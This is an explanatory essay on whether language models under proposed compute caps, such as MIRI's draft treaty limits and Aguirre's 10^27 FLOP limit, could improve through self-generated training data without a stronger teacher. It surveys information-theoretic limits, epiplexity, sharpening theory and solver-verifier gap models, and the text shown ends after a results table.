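# Self-improvement of compute-capped AI models without a stronger teacher

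## Compute caps, teachers and self-generated training data

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model. People propose caps because developers have recently made models more capable largely by training bigger networks on more text with more chips. A regulator can also measure the computation used to train a model, even though nobody can say in advance how dangerous the model will be. Under a ban on large training runs, "AIs could continue getting more capable" through better algorithms and software, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues concede in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the 2026 conference version of a draft treaty. They would therefore restrict research as well.

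Training data that models produce themselves could be one such route. A language model writes problems, solutions or whole documents, some process selects among them, and the developer trains the same model or its successor on the selection. This can raise a model's scores, but over repeated rounds the model may lose variety and accuracy, which researchers call model collapse. How much could a model at the cap improve this way without a stronger model to teach it?

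### Counting the computation

A neural network is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Running it consists almost entirely of multiplying inputs by weights and adding the products. Each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation (FLOP). Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP to process or produce one token, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. This estimate comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020).

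Training costs more, since after each prediction the training program also has to work out how to change every weight. This backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. *CWM* (2025), a report on a model for computer code, gives the reason: the program computes one set of gradients for the weights and another for the inputs. Adding the two passes gives 6N per token, so that

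- training on D tokens costs about 6 × N × D FLOP;
- generating T tokens costs about 2 × N × T FLOP.

Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text therefore takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of training runs, lists the same value for the smallest of three models in Meta's Llama 3 family. If that model then generated a trillion tokens, generation would take 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP and training on all of them another 4.8 × 10^22. Generation takes less compute than training here because every token is used. If a developer keeps only one token in ten, generation takes 20N FLOP per kept token, and training on that token takes 6N.

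The shortcut ignores attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones and takes more compute as the text gets longer. This omission hardly matters for large models and short texts. The fuller formula in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) implies that it matters most for small models with long contexts, which might include a capped model that writes out long chains of reasoning.

Developers use this computation in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of mostly human text. The resulting base model can continue a passage but does not reliably follow instructions or work through a problem step by step. Post-training covers all later training, in which the model imitates good answers, learns from human preferences, and practices on problems with checkable solutions.

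### Two proposed caps

*An International Agreement* (2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. Developers would have to declare runs above 10^22 FLOP beforehand, obtain approval and accept monitoring. Inspectors would count either the operations in the number format used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so developers could not get under the limits by using a less precise format. The post-training limit is worded to cover all models, though MIRI's commentary explains it as a restraint on models that predate the agreement.

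MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* presents its numbers as guesses. It says that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs, and argues that this is a reason to set the limit low. It estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run would cost around a million dollars. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest cluster that could stay outside monitored facilities, would need 730 days for a run that size and about a week for one of 10^22 FLOP.

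A much looser cap appears in the work of Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay whose current version dates from March 2025, argues for closing off superintelligence while keeping weaker AI tools. Chapter 8 of the essay sets out the numbers:

- a hard limit of 10^27 FLOP on the total computation behind any model output;
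- a second limit of 10^20 FLOP per second on the speed at which a system runs;
- compulsory reporting from 10^25 FLOP in total or 10^18 FLOP per second.

Aguirre noted at the time that 10^27 exceeded the training compute of any existing system. In an undated summary, Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and estimates that frontier training compute has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Loops 101*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly an octillion calculations, or nearly 10^27, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That figure is second-hand, and counting methods differ, so it supports only the rough conclusion that the largest training runs have reached about 10^27.

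| Limit or model | FLOP | Multiple of MIRI's ban | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI: monitoring begins | 10^22 | 0.01 | MIRI |
| MIRI: post-training limit | 10^23 | 0.1 | MIRI |
| Smallest Llama 3 model | 7.2 × 10^23 | 0.7 | Epoch AI |
| MIRI: training ban | 10^24 | 1 | MIRI |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 4 × 10^24 | 4 | MIRI |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 | Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 | 500 | Epoch AI |
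| GPT-6 Astra | nearly 10^27 | nearly 1,000 | Parekh |
| Aguirre: hard limit | 10^27 | 1,000 | Keep the Future Human |

The two caps differ by a factor of a thousand, and self-improvement is a different question at each. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model MIRI uses for comparison, and far below that of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. A developer at that limit would still do better today than the GPT-4 comparison suggests, because methods and data have improved. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year, and its researchers suspect that the recent pace is faster. At Aguirre's limit, the capped model would be about as large as any that now exists. Experiments on models with a few billion parameters provide fairly direct evidence about self-improvement under MIRI's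 cap, but for Aguirre's, outsiders depend mostly on what the large laboratories choose to publish.

### Where a stronger teacher comes in

The usual way to make a small model good is distillation, in which a developer trains the small model (the student) to imitate the outputs of a bigger one (the teacher). The student may learn from the teacher's finished text or, if the developer has access to the teacher's internals, from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. The teacher's text is a form of synthetic data, meaning data that comes from a model or a program instead of from people or recordings of the world.

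A teacher helps because a strong model can write out a full solution to any problem the developer poses, as many times as needed, whereas human text often gives a result and omits the steps. A weak model searching for such solutions by trial and error might almost never find one, and would then have nothing correct to learn from. Training the teacher already used the compute for that search. The student's own 6 × N × D omits it, although the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* would add the teacher's training to the student's total.

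A teacher can also help by selecting the student's training text. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages for which a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rated documents by educational value. A small classifier learned to reproduce the ratings and then filtered the pages. Compared with unfiltered text, the filtered pages raised scores by 12% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and by 24% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The selection therefore relied on a model trained with about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, which is well above MIRI's cap. It is hard for outsiders to tell which models had such help. Epoch AI quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as denying that any larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but there is little public evidence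 beyond his statement.

What a capped developer can use as a teacher depends on what else exists in the world.

- *No model above the cap.* The limit comes before anyone has exceeded it, or governments have destroyed everything larger. Aguirre's number described such a world in 2025.
- *Old models above the cap.* The limit applies to new training only, and people keep what they already have. MIRI's text allows this. Its researchers counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, and since the weights of many are public, they see no feasible way to stop people from using them. Owners could even go on post-training them up to 10^23 FLOP.
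- *Only peers at the cap.* Several developers have each trained a model up to the limit, and nothing stronger is available to any of them. A peer is no better overall, but its developers chose different text and different methods, so its outputs may contain things that another model lacks.

If older, stronger models are still available, a new model could improve for years by catching up with them, and nobody would learn whether it could have done so alone. The question of improvement without a stronger teacher therefore belongs to the other two cases, where the best available model is at the cap or the only possible teachers are the model's equals. An experiment on a small model is relevant to those cases only if no larger model served as a teacher, judge or filter.

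### Ways for a model to learn from its own output

A developer with one model and ten thousand mathematics problems could use self-training, self-play or self-critique. In self-training, the model learns from data it produced. The developer samples solutions from the model, keeps those on which most samples agree, and trains the model on them. In self-play, copies of the model take different roles. One copy, the proposer, writes new problems, and another, the solver, attempts them. In self-critique, the model drafts a solution, lists the errors it finds, and writes a second version, which becomes training data.

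All of these need a way to tell good output from bad, called a verifier. It might be a script that compares the final answer with an answer key, a proof checker that accepts or rejects each step of a formal proof, or the model itself grading its own output. An answer key makes the loop open because it brings in facts from outside the model. When the model grades its own output, the loop is closed and gets no outside signal. A closed loop depends on a generation-verification gap, meaning that the model must be better at recognising a good solution than at writing one.

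Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is now a common form of the open loop. The training program samples perhaps eight solutions to a problem, checks each final answer, and adjusts the weights so that solutions like the correct ones become more likely.

Researchers often measure the effect of such training with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves 30 of 100 problems with one attempt at each and 70 with sixteen, its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@16 is 70%. Training that raises pass@1 to 60% but leaves pass@16 at 70% has mostly made the model more consistent at solving problems it could already solve occasionally, which is called sharpening.

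The field uses these terms more loosely than they are defined here. Yang and colleagues count a system as self-improving if its loop runs without continuous human supervision and each round builds on the last, and they expressly allow teacher models inside the loop. That is reasonable for a survey of automation, but it means a paper with "self-improvement" in its title can contain no evidence about a model without a teacher.

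### What "keep improving" can mean

If a model solves 40% of a fixed test, one round of self-training might raise its score to 50% and further rounds might add nothing, which would be a one-time gain. Alternatively, successive rounds might raise the score to 50%, 55%, 57.5% and so on, each adding half as much as the one before, so that the model keeps improving but its score only approaches 60% without reaching it. The strongest claim is that the gains have no known limit, and that performance keeps rising on harder and harder tests for as long as the rounds continue.

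Two or three successful rounds are not enough to distinguish the second pattern from the third. The test can also mislead, because a score close to 100% stops rising even if the model is still improving.

Scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate computation to performance, give the one-time gain and the larger claims a common yardstick. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) models performance on a benchmark as

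−log(pass@k) = E(k) + C₀(k) / C^α(k),

where C is the pretraining computation and E(k), C₀(k) and α(k) are constants fitted for each k. More computation shrinks the last term and leaves the floor E(k) in place. A cap freezes C. As MIRI's researchers point out, though, curves of this kind assume fixed algorithms and fixed data quality, so the constants hold only for one way of training. Self-generated data would have to change the constants, and the dispute is over how much they can move and how many times.

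Every round uses computation, so a cap on total FLOP limits how many rounds a single model can go through. For the 8-billion-parameter model above, generating one token and training on it takes 8N, or 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP. A post-training run at MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP could use about 1.6 trillion such tokens if generation counted towards the limit, or about 2.1 trillion if only training did. Improvement without a known limit would require a succession of models, each trained from scratch within the cap, using better data than its predecessor had.

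## Whether a model can gain information from its own outputs

A model that trains only on its own text receives no input from the outside world. It follows from information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another, that such a model cannot end up with more information about its task than it had at the start. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply this proof to language models and conclude that self-generated data helps only when something outside the model takes part in the process. The proof is correct, but it assumes unlimited computation, which would also imply that nobody could learn anything by doing arithmetic.

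### The data processing inequality

Mutual information, written I(A;B), is the average number of bits by which learning B reduces uncertainty about A. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a forecaster answers such questions correctly 90% of the time, each forecast carries about 0.53 bits. A forecaster who is always right provides one bit per question, and so does one who is always wrong, because a listener can reverse the answer. Mutual information therefore measures how much someone could learn about A from B, which can be a lot even when B has low accuracy.

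In the argument about self-training, X is the task, for instance the correct answers to every question a user might ask. Z_t stands for the model's weights after t rounds. The model generates data D_t, and training on D_t produces the next model, Z_(t+1):

X → Z_t → D_t → Z_(t+1)

The arrows mean that each item depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. The data come from the model and random numbers, and the next model comes from the data and more random numbers, so neither step uses the task again. Someone who already has Z_t therefore learns nothing further about X from Z_(t+1). In symbols, I(X;Z_(t+1)|Z_t) = 0, where the bar means "given".

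The rest follows from the chain rule: what two things together reveal about X equals what the first reveals plus what the second adds for someone who has the first. The two models can go in either order:

I(X;Z_t,Z_(t+1)) = I(X;Z_t) + I(X;Z_(t+1)|Z_t)

I(X;Z_t,Z_(t+1)) = I(X;Z_(t+1)) + I(X;Z_t|Z_(t+1))

The last term of the first line is zero. Setting the two right-hand sides equal gives

I(X;Z_(t+1)) = I(X;Z_t) − I(X;Z_t|Z_(t+1)).

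The subtracted term is the information about the task that the old model contained and the new one lacks. It cannot be negative, so

I(X;Z_(t+1)) ≤ I(X;Z_t).

This is the data processing inequality, which holds for any network, training method and amount of computation. It also holds if training continues from the old weights, since the new model still depends on the task only through the old one.

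Li and colleagues describe model collapse as the predicted outcome, because real training uses finite samples and introduces errors, but the inequality alone does not predict a loss. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) works out the ideal case, in which a model trains on unlimited samples from its predecessor and fits them perfectly. The best possible successor is an exact copy. Whether real training does much worse depends on its details.

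By sampling each token at random according to its probability, a model can write a thousand different solutions to one problem, including some that no person has ever written. But the random numbers are unrelated to the task, so they provide no evidence about which solution is right, and selecting it requires something other than sampling. Adding an independent random number R to the model leaves its information about X unchanged: I(X;Z_t,R) = I(X;Z_t).

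A closed loop can still raise test scores for a while through sharpening, which the inequality permits. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, "7", in 40% of its samples and spreads the other 60% over many wrong answers. A program can count the samples, pick "7" and train the model to give it every time. The score on that problem rises from 40% to nearly 100%, but the mutual information does not rise, because anyone with the weights could have done the same count before the training.

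### Signals from outside the model

The chain above describes a closed loop. An open loop adds an outside signal S, such as an answer key. The next model now depends on the task through the old model and the signal together, and the same derivation gives

I(X;Z_(t+1)) ≤ I(X;Z_t) + I(X;S|Z_t).

The new term is the information the signal gives about the task beyond what the model already contains. It limits how large the gain can be but doesn't guarantee any gain. An answer key to 10,000 problems contains a fixed amount of information, so once the model has absorbed it, further passes over the key add no information.

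A verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" carries at most one bit, and less when the result is predictable. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, each verdict carries about 0.08 bits on average. A million verdicts can supply at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, about the size of a 20,000-word text file. Li and colleagues argue that a model can still learn a lot from these bits because a verdict treats all correct answers alike, so none of its information is about their wording. They may be right, but the small total could also mean that much of what a model gains from such training is not new information in this sense.

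The paper's list of outside signals includes proof checkers, program tests and experiments, but also fixed teacher models and frozen judges. A capped developer has no stronger teacher. Freezing a judge keeps its standard steady, but adds no information if the judge is a copy of the original model, Z_0. Every later model then still depends on the task only through Z_0, so none can contain more information about the task than Z_0 did.

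The same researchers' unfinished work includes an example of why steadiness matters. They trained a judge model to decide whether responses met requirements such as being concise or following a requested format. In one variant they withheld the requirements, so the judge had to infer them from the conversation. They then trained it repeatedly on its own earlier verdicts, while keeping the responses it assessed the same. Its acceptance rate fell each round until it rejected nearly everything. Each round's criticisms looked reasonable on their own, so someone who inspected only one round would have missed the drift. Li and colleagues report no acceptance rates, and the inequality would fit a judge that grew more lenient equally well. The example illustrates a danger of closed judging but doesn't establish how common it is.

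An inconsistent judge can be less harmful than a drifting one. In another experiment, the researchers gave a judge explicit requirements and had it score 1,000 responses 16 times each. All 16 scorings agreed on every requirement for only 24% of the responses. Training against this judge still produced a model that generalised well beyond its training tasks. Independent errors tend to cancel over many examples instead of accumulating as a consistent bias does.

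Zenil and colleagues calculate how much outside information a loop needs, using a simplified model that replaces a share of its own distribution with the true one in each round. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error remaining after t rounds is 1/(t+1) of the original, so it vanishes in the long run even though the outside share shrinks towards zero. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half of the original. The outcome in this model depends on the sum of the shares over all rounds. A real network, however, does not learn by simple averaging.

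### The cost of working things out

By the measure used so far, someone who knows the rules of multiplication already has all the information about 4,729 × 8,316, because the rules allow exactly one answer and leave no uncertainty. Most people still have to work it out, and having the answer, 39,326,364, is more useful than having the rules alone. Similarly, the rules of Go fit on a page and determine which moves are best in every position, but no player can tell what those moves are just by reading the rules, and programs have become much stronger by playing against themselves.

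This difficulty also arises in the open loop. Suppose a model contains the rules of arithmetic and a calculator checks its multiplication. The calculator's verdicts follow from those rules, so I(X;S|Z_t) is zero for an observer with unlimited computing power. Taken literally, the bound implies that the model can learn nothing from the calculator. The same is true of a proof checker if the model contains the axioms and rules of inference. Li and colleagues count proof checkers among the signals that add information. That makes sense only for a learner that cannot work out the verdicts itself, but their equations have no term for how much a learner can compute.

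### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build that limit into the definition of information. They consider all the programs that could predict a dataset D within a time limit T. Each program P has two costs: its own length in bits, |P|, and the average number of bits needed to record the data with the help of its predictions, E[log₂ 1/P(D)]. Let P* be the program with the lowest total cost. Then

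- epiplexity is S_T(D) = |P*|, the amount of structure that a learner with this budget can find in the data;
- time-bounded entropy is H_T(D) = E[log₂ 1/P*(D)], the part that still looks random to that learner.

A long run of alternating zeros and ones has low entropy and low epiplexity, because a very short program predicts it. Coin flips have high entropy but almost no epiplexity. For neural networks, the researchers measure T in FLOP and count both training and running the model, using the same 6ND and 2ND estimates that apply to a compute cap. Nobody can search through all programs, so the researchers estimate epiplexity from training runs. A rough estimate is the area between the curve of a model's prediction error during training and the error's final level. Data that a model keeps learning from for a long time give a large area.

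The researchers use these definitions to address three apparent paradoxes:

- *Processing cannot create information.* Yet mathematicians learn new things by reasoning from axioms. The answer is that a theorem can be out of reach for a limited reasoner even when the axioms imply it.
- *The order of the data does not matter.* Yet multiplying two large primes is easy, while recovering them from their product is hard.
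- *A model that learns to predict data can learn no more than the process that produced them.* Yet the author of a murder mystery can simply choose the culprit, whereas a reader who wants to predict the name has to infer it from the clues.

Their experiment on the first paradox uses cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Those three cells have eight possible combinations of values, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. The researchers started from random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Each rule's dataset held 100 million tokens. The first row and the rule determine the last row, so under ordinary information theory there is no uncertainty about the last row in any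 of the three cases below.

| Rule | What it does to the row | How training went | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Flips every cell and shifts the row by one place | Error fell quickly, then levelled off | Low | Low |
| 30 | Scrambles the row | No progress | Low | High |
| 54 | Produces complex patterns that are partly predictable | Error kept falling with more computation | High | Medium |

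The three datasets took about the same amount of computation to produce, but only rule 54 gave the models much to learn. Finzi and colleagues suggest generating data with processes that have no simple, quick inverse. A model might do this by multiplying pairs of primes, then training on the reversed problem, with the product as the question and the primes as the answer. It would get correct solutions to a hard task by doing an easy one, without a teacher. The primes would have to be small enough, though, or the reversed problem would look as random to the learner as rule 30's output.

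How much structure a model learns from data also depends on its compute budget. While the budget was small but growing, models that predicted the final row of rule 54 directly had to learn more and more of its recurring patterns, and the measured epiplexity rose. Above a certain budget, a model that wrote out the intermediate rows did better with a much shorter program, probably because it applied the rule repeatedly, and the epiplexity dropped abruptly. The researchers regard this as an unusual case and expect more computation to reveal more structure in natural data. If so, a developer's compute cap would limit what its model can learn, even from data that took little computation to generate.

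Epiplexity does not measure whether the structure is useful. A model could learn a lot about cellular automata without getting better at chemistry. The researchers did find a connection in chess, where they trained models on the same games in two formats. Putting the final board before the moves produced higher epiplexity than the usual order. After further training, the models trained on this format first matched the others on chess puzzles and were better at judging which side was ahead. The theory is less developed than the experiments. The proof that high-epiplexity data exist guarantees only that epiplexity grows logarithmically with the size of the data, which is far slower than the growth estimated for natural text.

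In these experiments, ordinary programs or human players produced the data. A language model doing the same work would make mistakes. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it completes a 50-step calculation without error only about 60% of the time. Repeating the calculation and taking the most common answer removes many random errors, but a misunderstanding of the rules would recur every time and enter the training data. A calculator or proof checker can therefore be valuable even if an ideal reasoner would learn nothing new from its results.

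### Gaining access to information and adding it

In a paper first posted in January 2026 and since revised, Zenil and colleagues draw a similar distinction between making information accessible and adding it, without introducing a new measure of information. The paper's main subject is whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method that considers every program able to produce the data and gives shorter ones more weight.

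A row of 1,024 closed boxes, one of which holds a coin, contains 10 bits of information about the coin's position. A learner that has opened no boxes has none of these bits. After opening half the boxes it has 5.5 bits on average, and after opening them all it has 10. The learner gains access to the contents without changing them. Similarly, factoring a number or running a long simulation reveals consequences already contained in the input, whereas a measurement or an experiment changes the input itself.

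The paper lists independent verification alongside experiments as a source of new input. That fits a laboratory test, but a proof checker's verdict can be computed, just as the factors of a number can, so it is a result of computation rather than new input.

Two small experiments in the paper match the two sides of this distinction. Both use 48 short programs that generate sequences of zeros and ones. In one, the researchers fixed the first 16 digits and let a search consider longer and longer candidate programs. With more computation, the best search method extracted more from the same evidence, eventually predicting the next 64 digits with 74.8% accuracy, against 54.4% for a small neural network trained on the same 16 digits. However, the comparison favours the search because its list of candidates included the right program, an outside hint that the network lacked.

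The other experiment compared three learners over 14 rounds, each starting with eight digits. The first added its own predictions to its evidence, and its accuracy on later digits stayed at 53.8%. The second received one true digit per round from a random position and reached 99.0%. The third asked for the digit it was most uncertain about and reached 100%. All three perfectly fitted the evidence they had accepted, so internal consistency did not show which were improving. The first learner's failure was expected, because several programs fit the same eight digits and more thinking could not determine which one had produced the sequence.

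Zenil and colleagues conclude that to improve, a model that retrains on its own data must also construct explicit candidates, such as programs, equations or proofs, and submit them to tests whose results it does not control. They call this symbolic model synthesis. By their account, game self-play and proof search are open loops because the rules of the game and the proof checker stay fixed regardless of the model's outputs. Improvement across many fields is harder because the tests may need to change as the model does.

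The researchers claim in the paper's subtitle that self-improvement is "not near" without such synthesis, but their argument is more modest. They say they have no general proof of impossibility, and they accept that a neural network might carry out the synthesis internally. In the current version, they also reject as too strong the claim that the outside share of training data must stay above a fixed minimum. They would accept as a counterexample a system that makes sustained, externally confirmed discoveries in changing fields without independent evaluation or anything equivalent to synthesis. Such a case would be hard to recognise, because a defender of the thesis could always say that a successful network had performed the synthesis internally.

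### Outside facts and computable consequences

For a capped model without a teacher, the useful question is whether the information it already has settles the answer. Some facts have to come from the world:

- the winner of an election held after the model's training text ends;
- the mass of the electron, which physicists measure because no known theory gives its value;
- whether a particular patient is allergic to penicillin.

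Other answers are consequences that a model could work out from rules it already has:

- the product of two fifty-digit numbers;
- the best move in a given Go position;
- the output of a given computer program on a given input.

A closed loop can at most guess the answers to the questions about the election, the electron and the allergy, however long it runs. The computable answers differ greatly in how much computation they need. The product takes a few thousand small steps, while no computer can find the best move in an early Go position with certainty. Many practical tasks contain both kinds of question. An engineering model could calculate the load on every beam of a proposed bridge from the drawings, but someone would still have to test the steel.

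## Whether self-training adds abilities or concentrates existing ones

Researchers disagree about whether self-training can teach a model to solve problems that were out of its reach, or whether it only sharpens the model, making it more reliable at finding solutions it could already find. If it only sharpens, self-training stops improving the model once it finds those solutions routinely, and a developer at a compute cap would get a limited benefit.

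### Why a model can judge better than it writes

Checking an answer often takes less work than finding one, as with the prime factors of a large number. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, point out a similar asymmetry in language models. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability it gives to a complete response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Computing that product for a given response is easy, but finding the response with the highest product is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method is fast for every model and prompt.

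A model that writes two-word responses might start with "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40% of the time. If five equally likely words can follow "A", each response that starts with "A" has a probability of 12%. If one word follows "B" 90% of the time, that response has a probability of 36%. A program that always picks the most likely next word would start with "A" and miss the most likely response. A program that samples ten complete responses and compares their probabilities would almost certainly find it.

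The generation-verification gap measures how much a model's accuracy improves when it picks from several of its own attempts. If its single attempts are correct 50% of the time, and the attempt it picks out of eight is correct 62% of the time, the gap is 12 percentage points. Training the model to imitate its picks moves the accuracy of its single attempts towards 62%. If the model picked at random, its picks would be correct 50% of the time and the gap would be zero.

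### Sharpening and its target

Huang and colleagues turn this idea into a formal goal. Let π(y|x) be the probability that a model gives response y to prompt x, and let y*(x) be the base model's most likely response. For prompts x drawn at random, a trained model π̂ is (ε, δ)-sharpened if

P[π̂(y*(x)|x) ≥ 1 − δ] ≥ 1 − ε.

For example, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the trained model must give the base model's most likely response at least 90% of the time on at least 95% of prompts.

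The definition does not mention correctness. If the base model gives a particular wrong response 30% of the time and the correct one 20% of the time, perfect sharpening reduces its accuracy on that problem from 20% to zero. After successful training, the new model's most likely response is still y*(x), so in this theory a second round on the same prompts produces no further gain.

Huang and colleagues tested whether a model's most likely response is usually a good one. They took 50 samples per question from each of seven models, on six tasks in mathematics, logic and science, and selected the response with the highest probability. The selected response beat a single random sample for every model and task. It also beat greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, on at least one task for each model, but for some models it did worse on others. One cause was that short responses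 tend to have higher probabilities, because fewer token probabilities are multiplied together. On school mathematics problems, the responses selected from one GPT-3.5 model left out reasoning that the model needed. A majority vote over final answers usually brought larger gains than selecting the most likely response.

The researchers then trained two of the models to imitate the selected responses. On MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose by 19% over greedy decoding for Phi-3.5-Mini and by 9% for Mistral-7B. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, Phi-3.5-Mini gained less than 2%. These figures are on the favourable side because the researchers chose combinations that had looked promising in the sampling experiments and reported each run's best checkpoint, which a developer without an answer key could not identify.

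### Coverage

Selection can only help if at least one sample is correct. If each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance that one sample is correct | Chance of at least one in 64 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | 59 |
| 1% | 47% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | about 3,000 |
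| one in a million | 0.006% | about 3 million |

A compute cap limits how many problems a developer can solve by sampling for rare correct solutions. A model with 8 billion parameters uses about 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP to write a solution of 1,000 tokens. If one solution in a million is correct, a 95% chance of finding one takes about 3 million attempts, or 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP. If generation counted towards MIRI's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP, about 2,000 such problems would use up the whole limit and leave nothing for training.

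Huang and colleagues express the same constraint as a coverage coefficient,

C = E[1/π_base(y*(x)|x)],

where E is the average over prompts. If the most likely response has a probability of 5% on every prompt, C is 20. If it has 50% on half of the prompts and 0.1% on the other half, C is 501, so the hard prompts dominate. The researchers prove that any method that only samples responses and reads off their probabilities needs, in the worst case, a number of samples that grows roughly in proportion to C/ε².

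This condition is strict because it concerns one exact text. A 500-token response with a probability of 99% per token has a total probability of only 0.7%, and with 90% per token the total is about 10^-23. The researchers therefore also analyse a looser version that accepts responses close to the most likely one. The requirement is looser still for mathematics problems, because many different texts lead to the same correct answer. A model can answer correctly 5% of the time even if each of those texts is very unlikely.

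### Imitation and reinforcement learning

The theory covers two ways to sharpen a model. In the fine-tuning version, the developer samples N responses to each prompt, keeps the most likely one and trains the model to imitate it. For a fixed δ, this method needs no more samples than the proven minimum, up to logarithmic factors. But it can't teach the model a response that wasn't among the samples.

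In the reinforcement learning version, the developer looks for the model π that maximises

E[log π_base(y|x)] − β × D(π‖π_base).

The first term rewards responses that the base model considers likely. D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model has moved from the base model, and β sets the strength of the penalty on D. The best solution raises every base probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales the results so they sum to one. If three responses start at 50%, 30% and 20%, then β = 1 squares the probabilities and gives about 66%, 24% and 11%. A smaller penalty of β = 0.25 raises them to the fifth power, which gives the most likely response about 92%.

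On a fixed set of samples, this version also depends on coverage. It also needs a clear margin between the best response and the runner-up, since otherwise their rewards are nearly equal. Its advantage appears when the training program explores by adding a bonus for trying responses the model has rarely produced. The number of samples needed then depends on how easily the model can generalise from the responses it has tried to those it has not. For one simple class of models, the researchers show that exploration needs exponentially fewer samples than fine-tuning. They proved this for idealised learners, and tested only the fine-tuning version on language models. Exploration also gets the model to y*(x) faster, but does not make y*(x) more likely to be correct.

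### The solver-verifier gap model

In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) try to predict the course of training, whereas sharpening theory describes where it should end up. They credit the underlying idea of the gap to a 2025 paper by Song and colleagues.

The measure of quality is uncertainty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a response. U_s, the average uncertainty of ordinary samples, represents the model as solver. U_v, the average uncertainty of selected responses, represents the model as verifier. To select a response, the model scores several of its own, and a program discards those with low scores and keeps the remaining response with the lowest uncertainty per token. The gap is G = U_s − U_v.

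The researchers borrow an analogy from physics, in which the gap acts like potential energy and drives both quantities down:

dU_s/dt = −αE

dU_v/dt = −βE

E ≈ kG − b

Here t counts passes through the training prompts, and α, β, k and b are constants to be fitted. The solution is an exponential approach to a limit:

U_s(t) ≈ U_s(∞) + A × e^(−k(α−β)t)

U_s(∞) = U_s(0) − A, where A = α/(α−β) × (G(0) − b/k).

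Suppose U_s starts at 100 and U_v at 80, with α = 0.3, β = 0.1, k = 1 and b = 0. Then A is 1.5 × 20 = 30. The solver's and verifier's uncertainties both fall to 70, which closes the gap. The remaining improvement halves every three and a half passes. If the verifier did not improve (β = 0), the solver's uncertainty would stop at 80, the verifier's starting value.

The limit depends on Sun and colleagues' assumption that α is larger than β, so that the solver improves faster than the verifier and catches up with it. As β approaches α, the gap hardly closes and the predicted improvement grows until uncertainty reaches its floor of zero. The equations therefore do not prove that self-training must stop. Oddly, they also imply that if two models are equally good verifiers and share the same constants, the one that starts as the worse solver ends up ahead, because its larger gap drives more improvement.

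Exponential curves fitted the measured uncertainty of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, well over ten passes in all four settings that Sun and colleagues plotted, with R² above 0.9 (1 is a perfect fit). However, ten points on a smoothly flattening curve are weak evidence for any particular formula. Accuracy is more informative than uncertainty, because training minimises uncertainty directly and a model can become certain of wrong answers. Sun and colleagues measured accuracy on the training problems, whose answers the self-training loop did not use. In further runs, they replaced some of the selected responses with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model.

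| Model | Test | Before | After self-training | With some DeepSeek-V3 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | MATH | 30.3% | 45.1% | 46.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | GSM8K | 73.4% | 88.5% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 36.0% | 49.2% | 52.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 63.1% | 88.7% | 87.9% |

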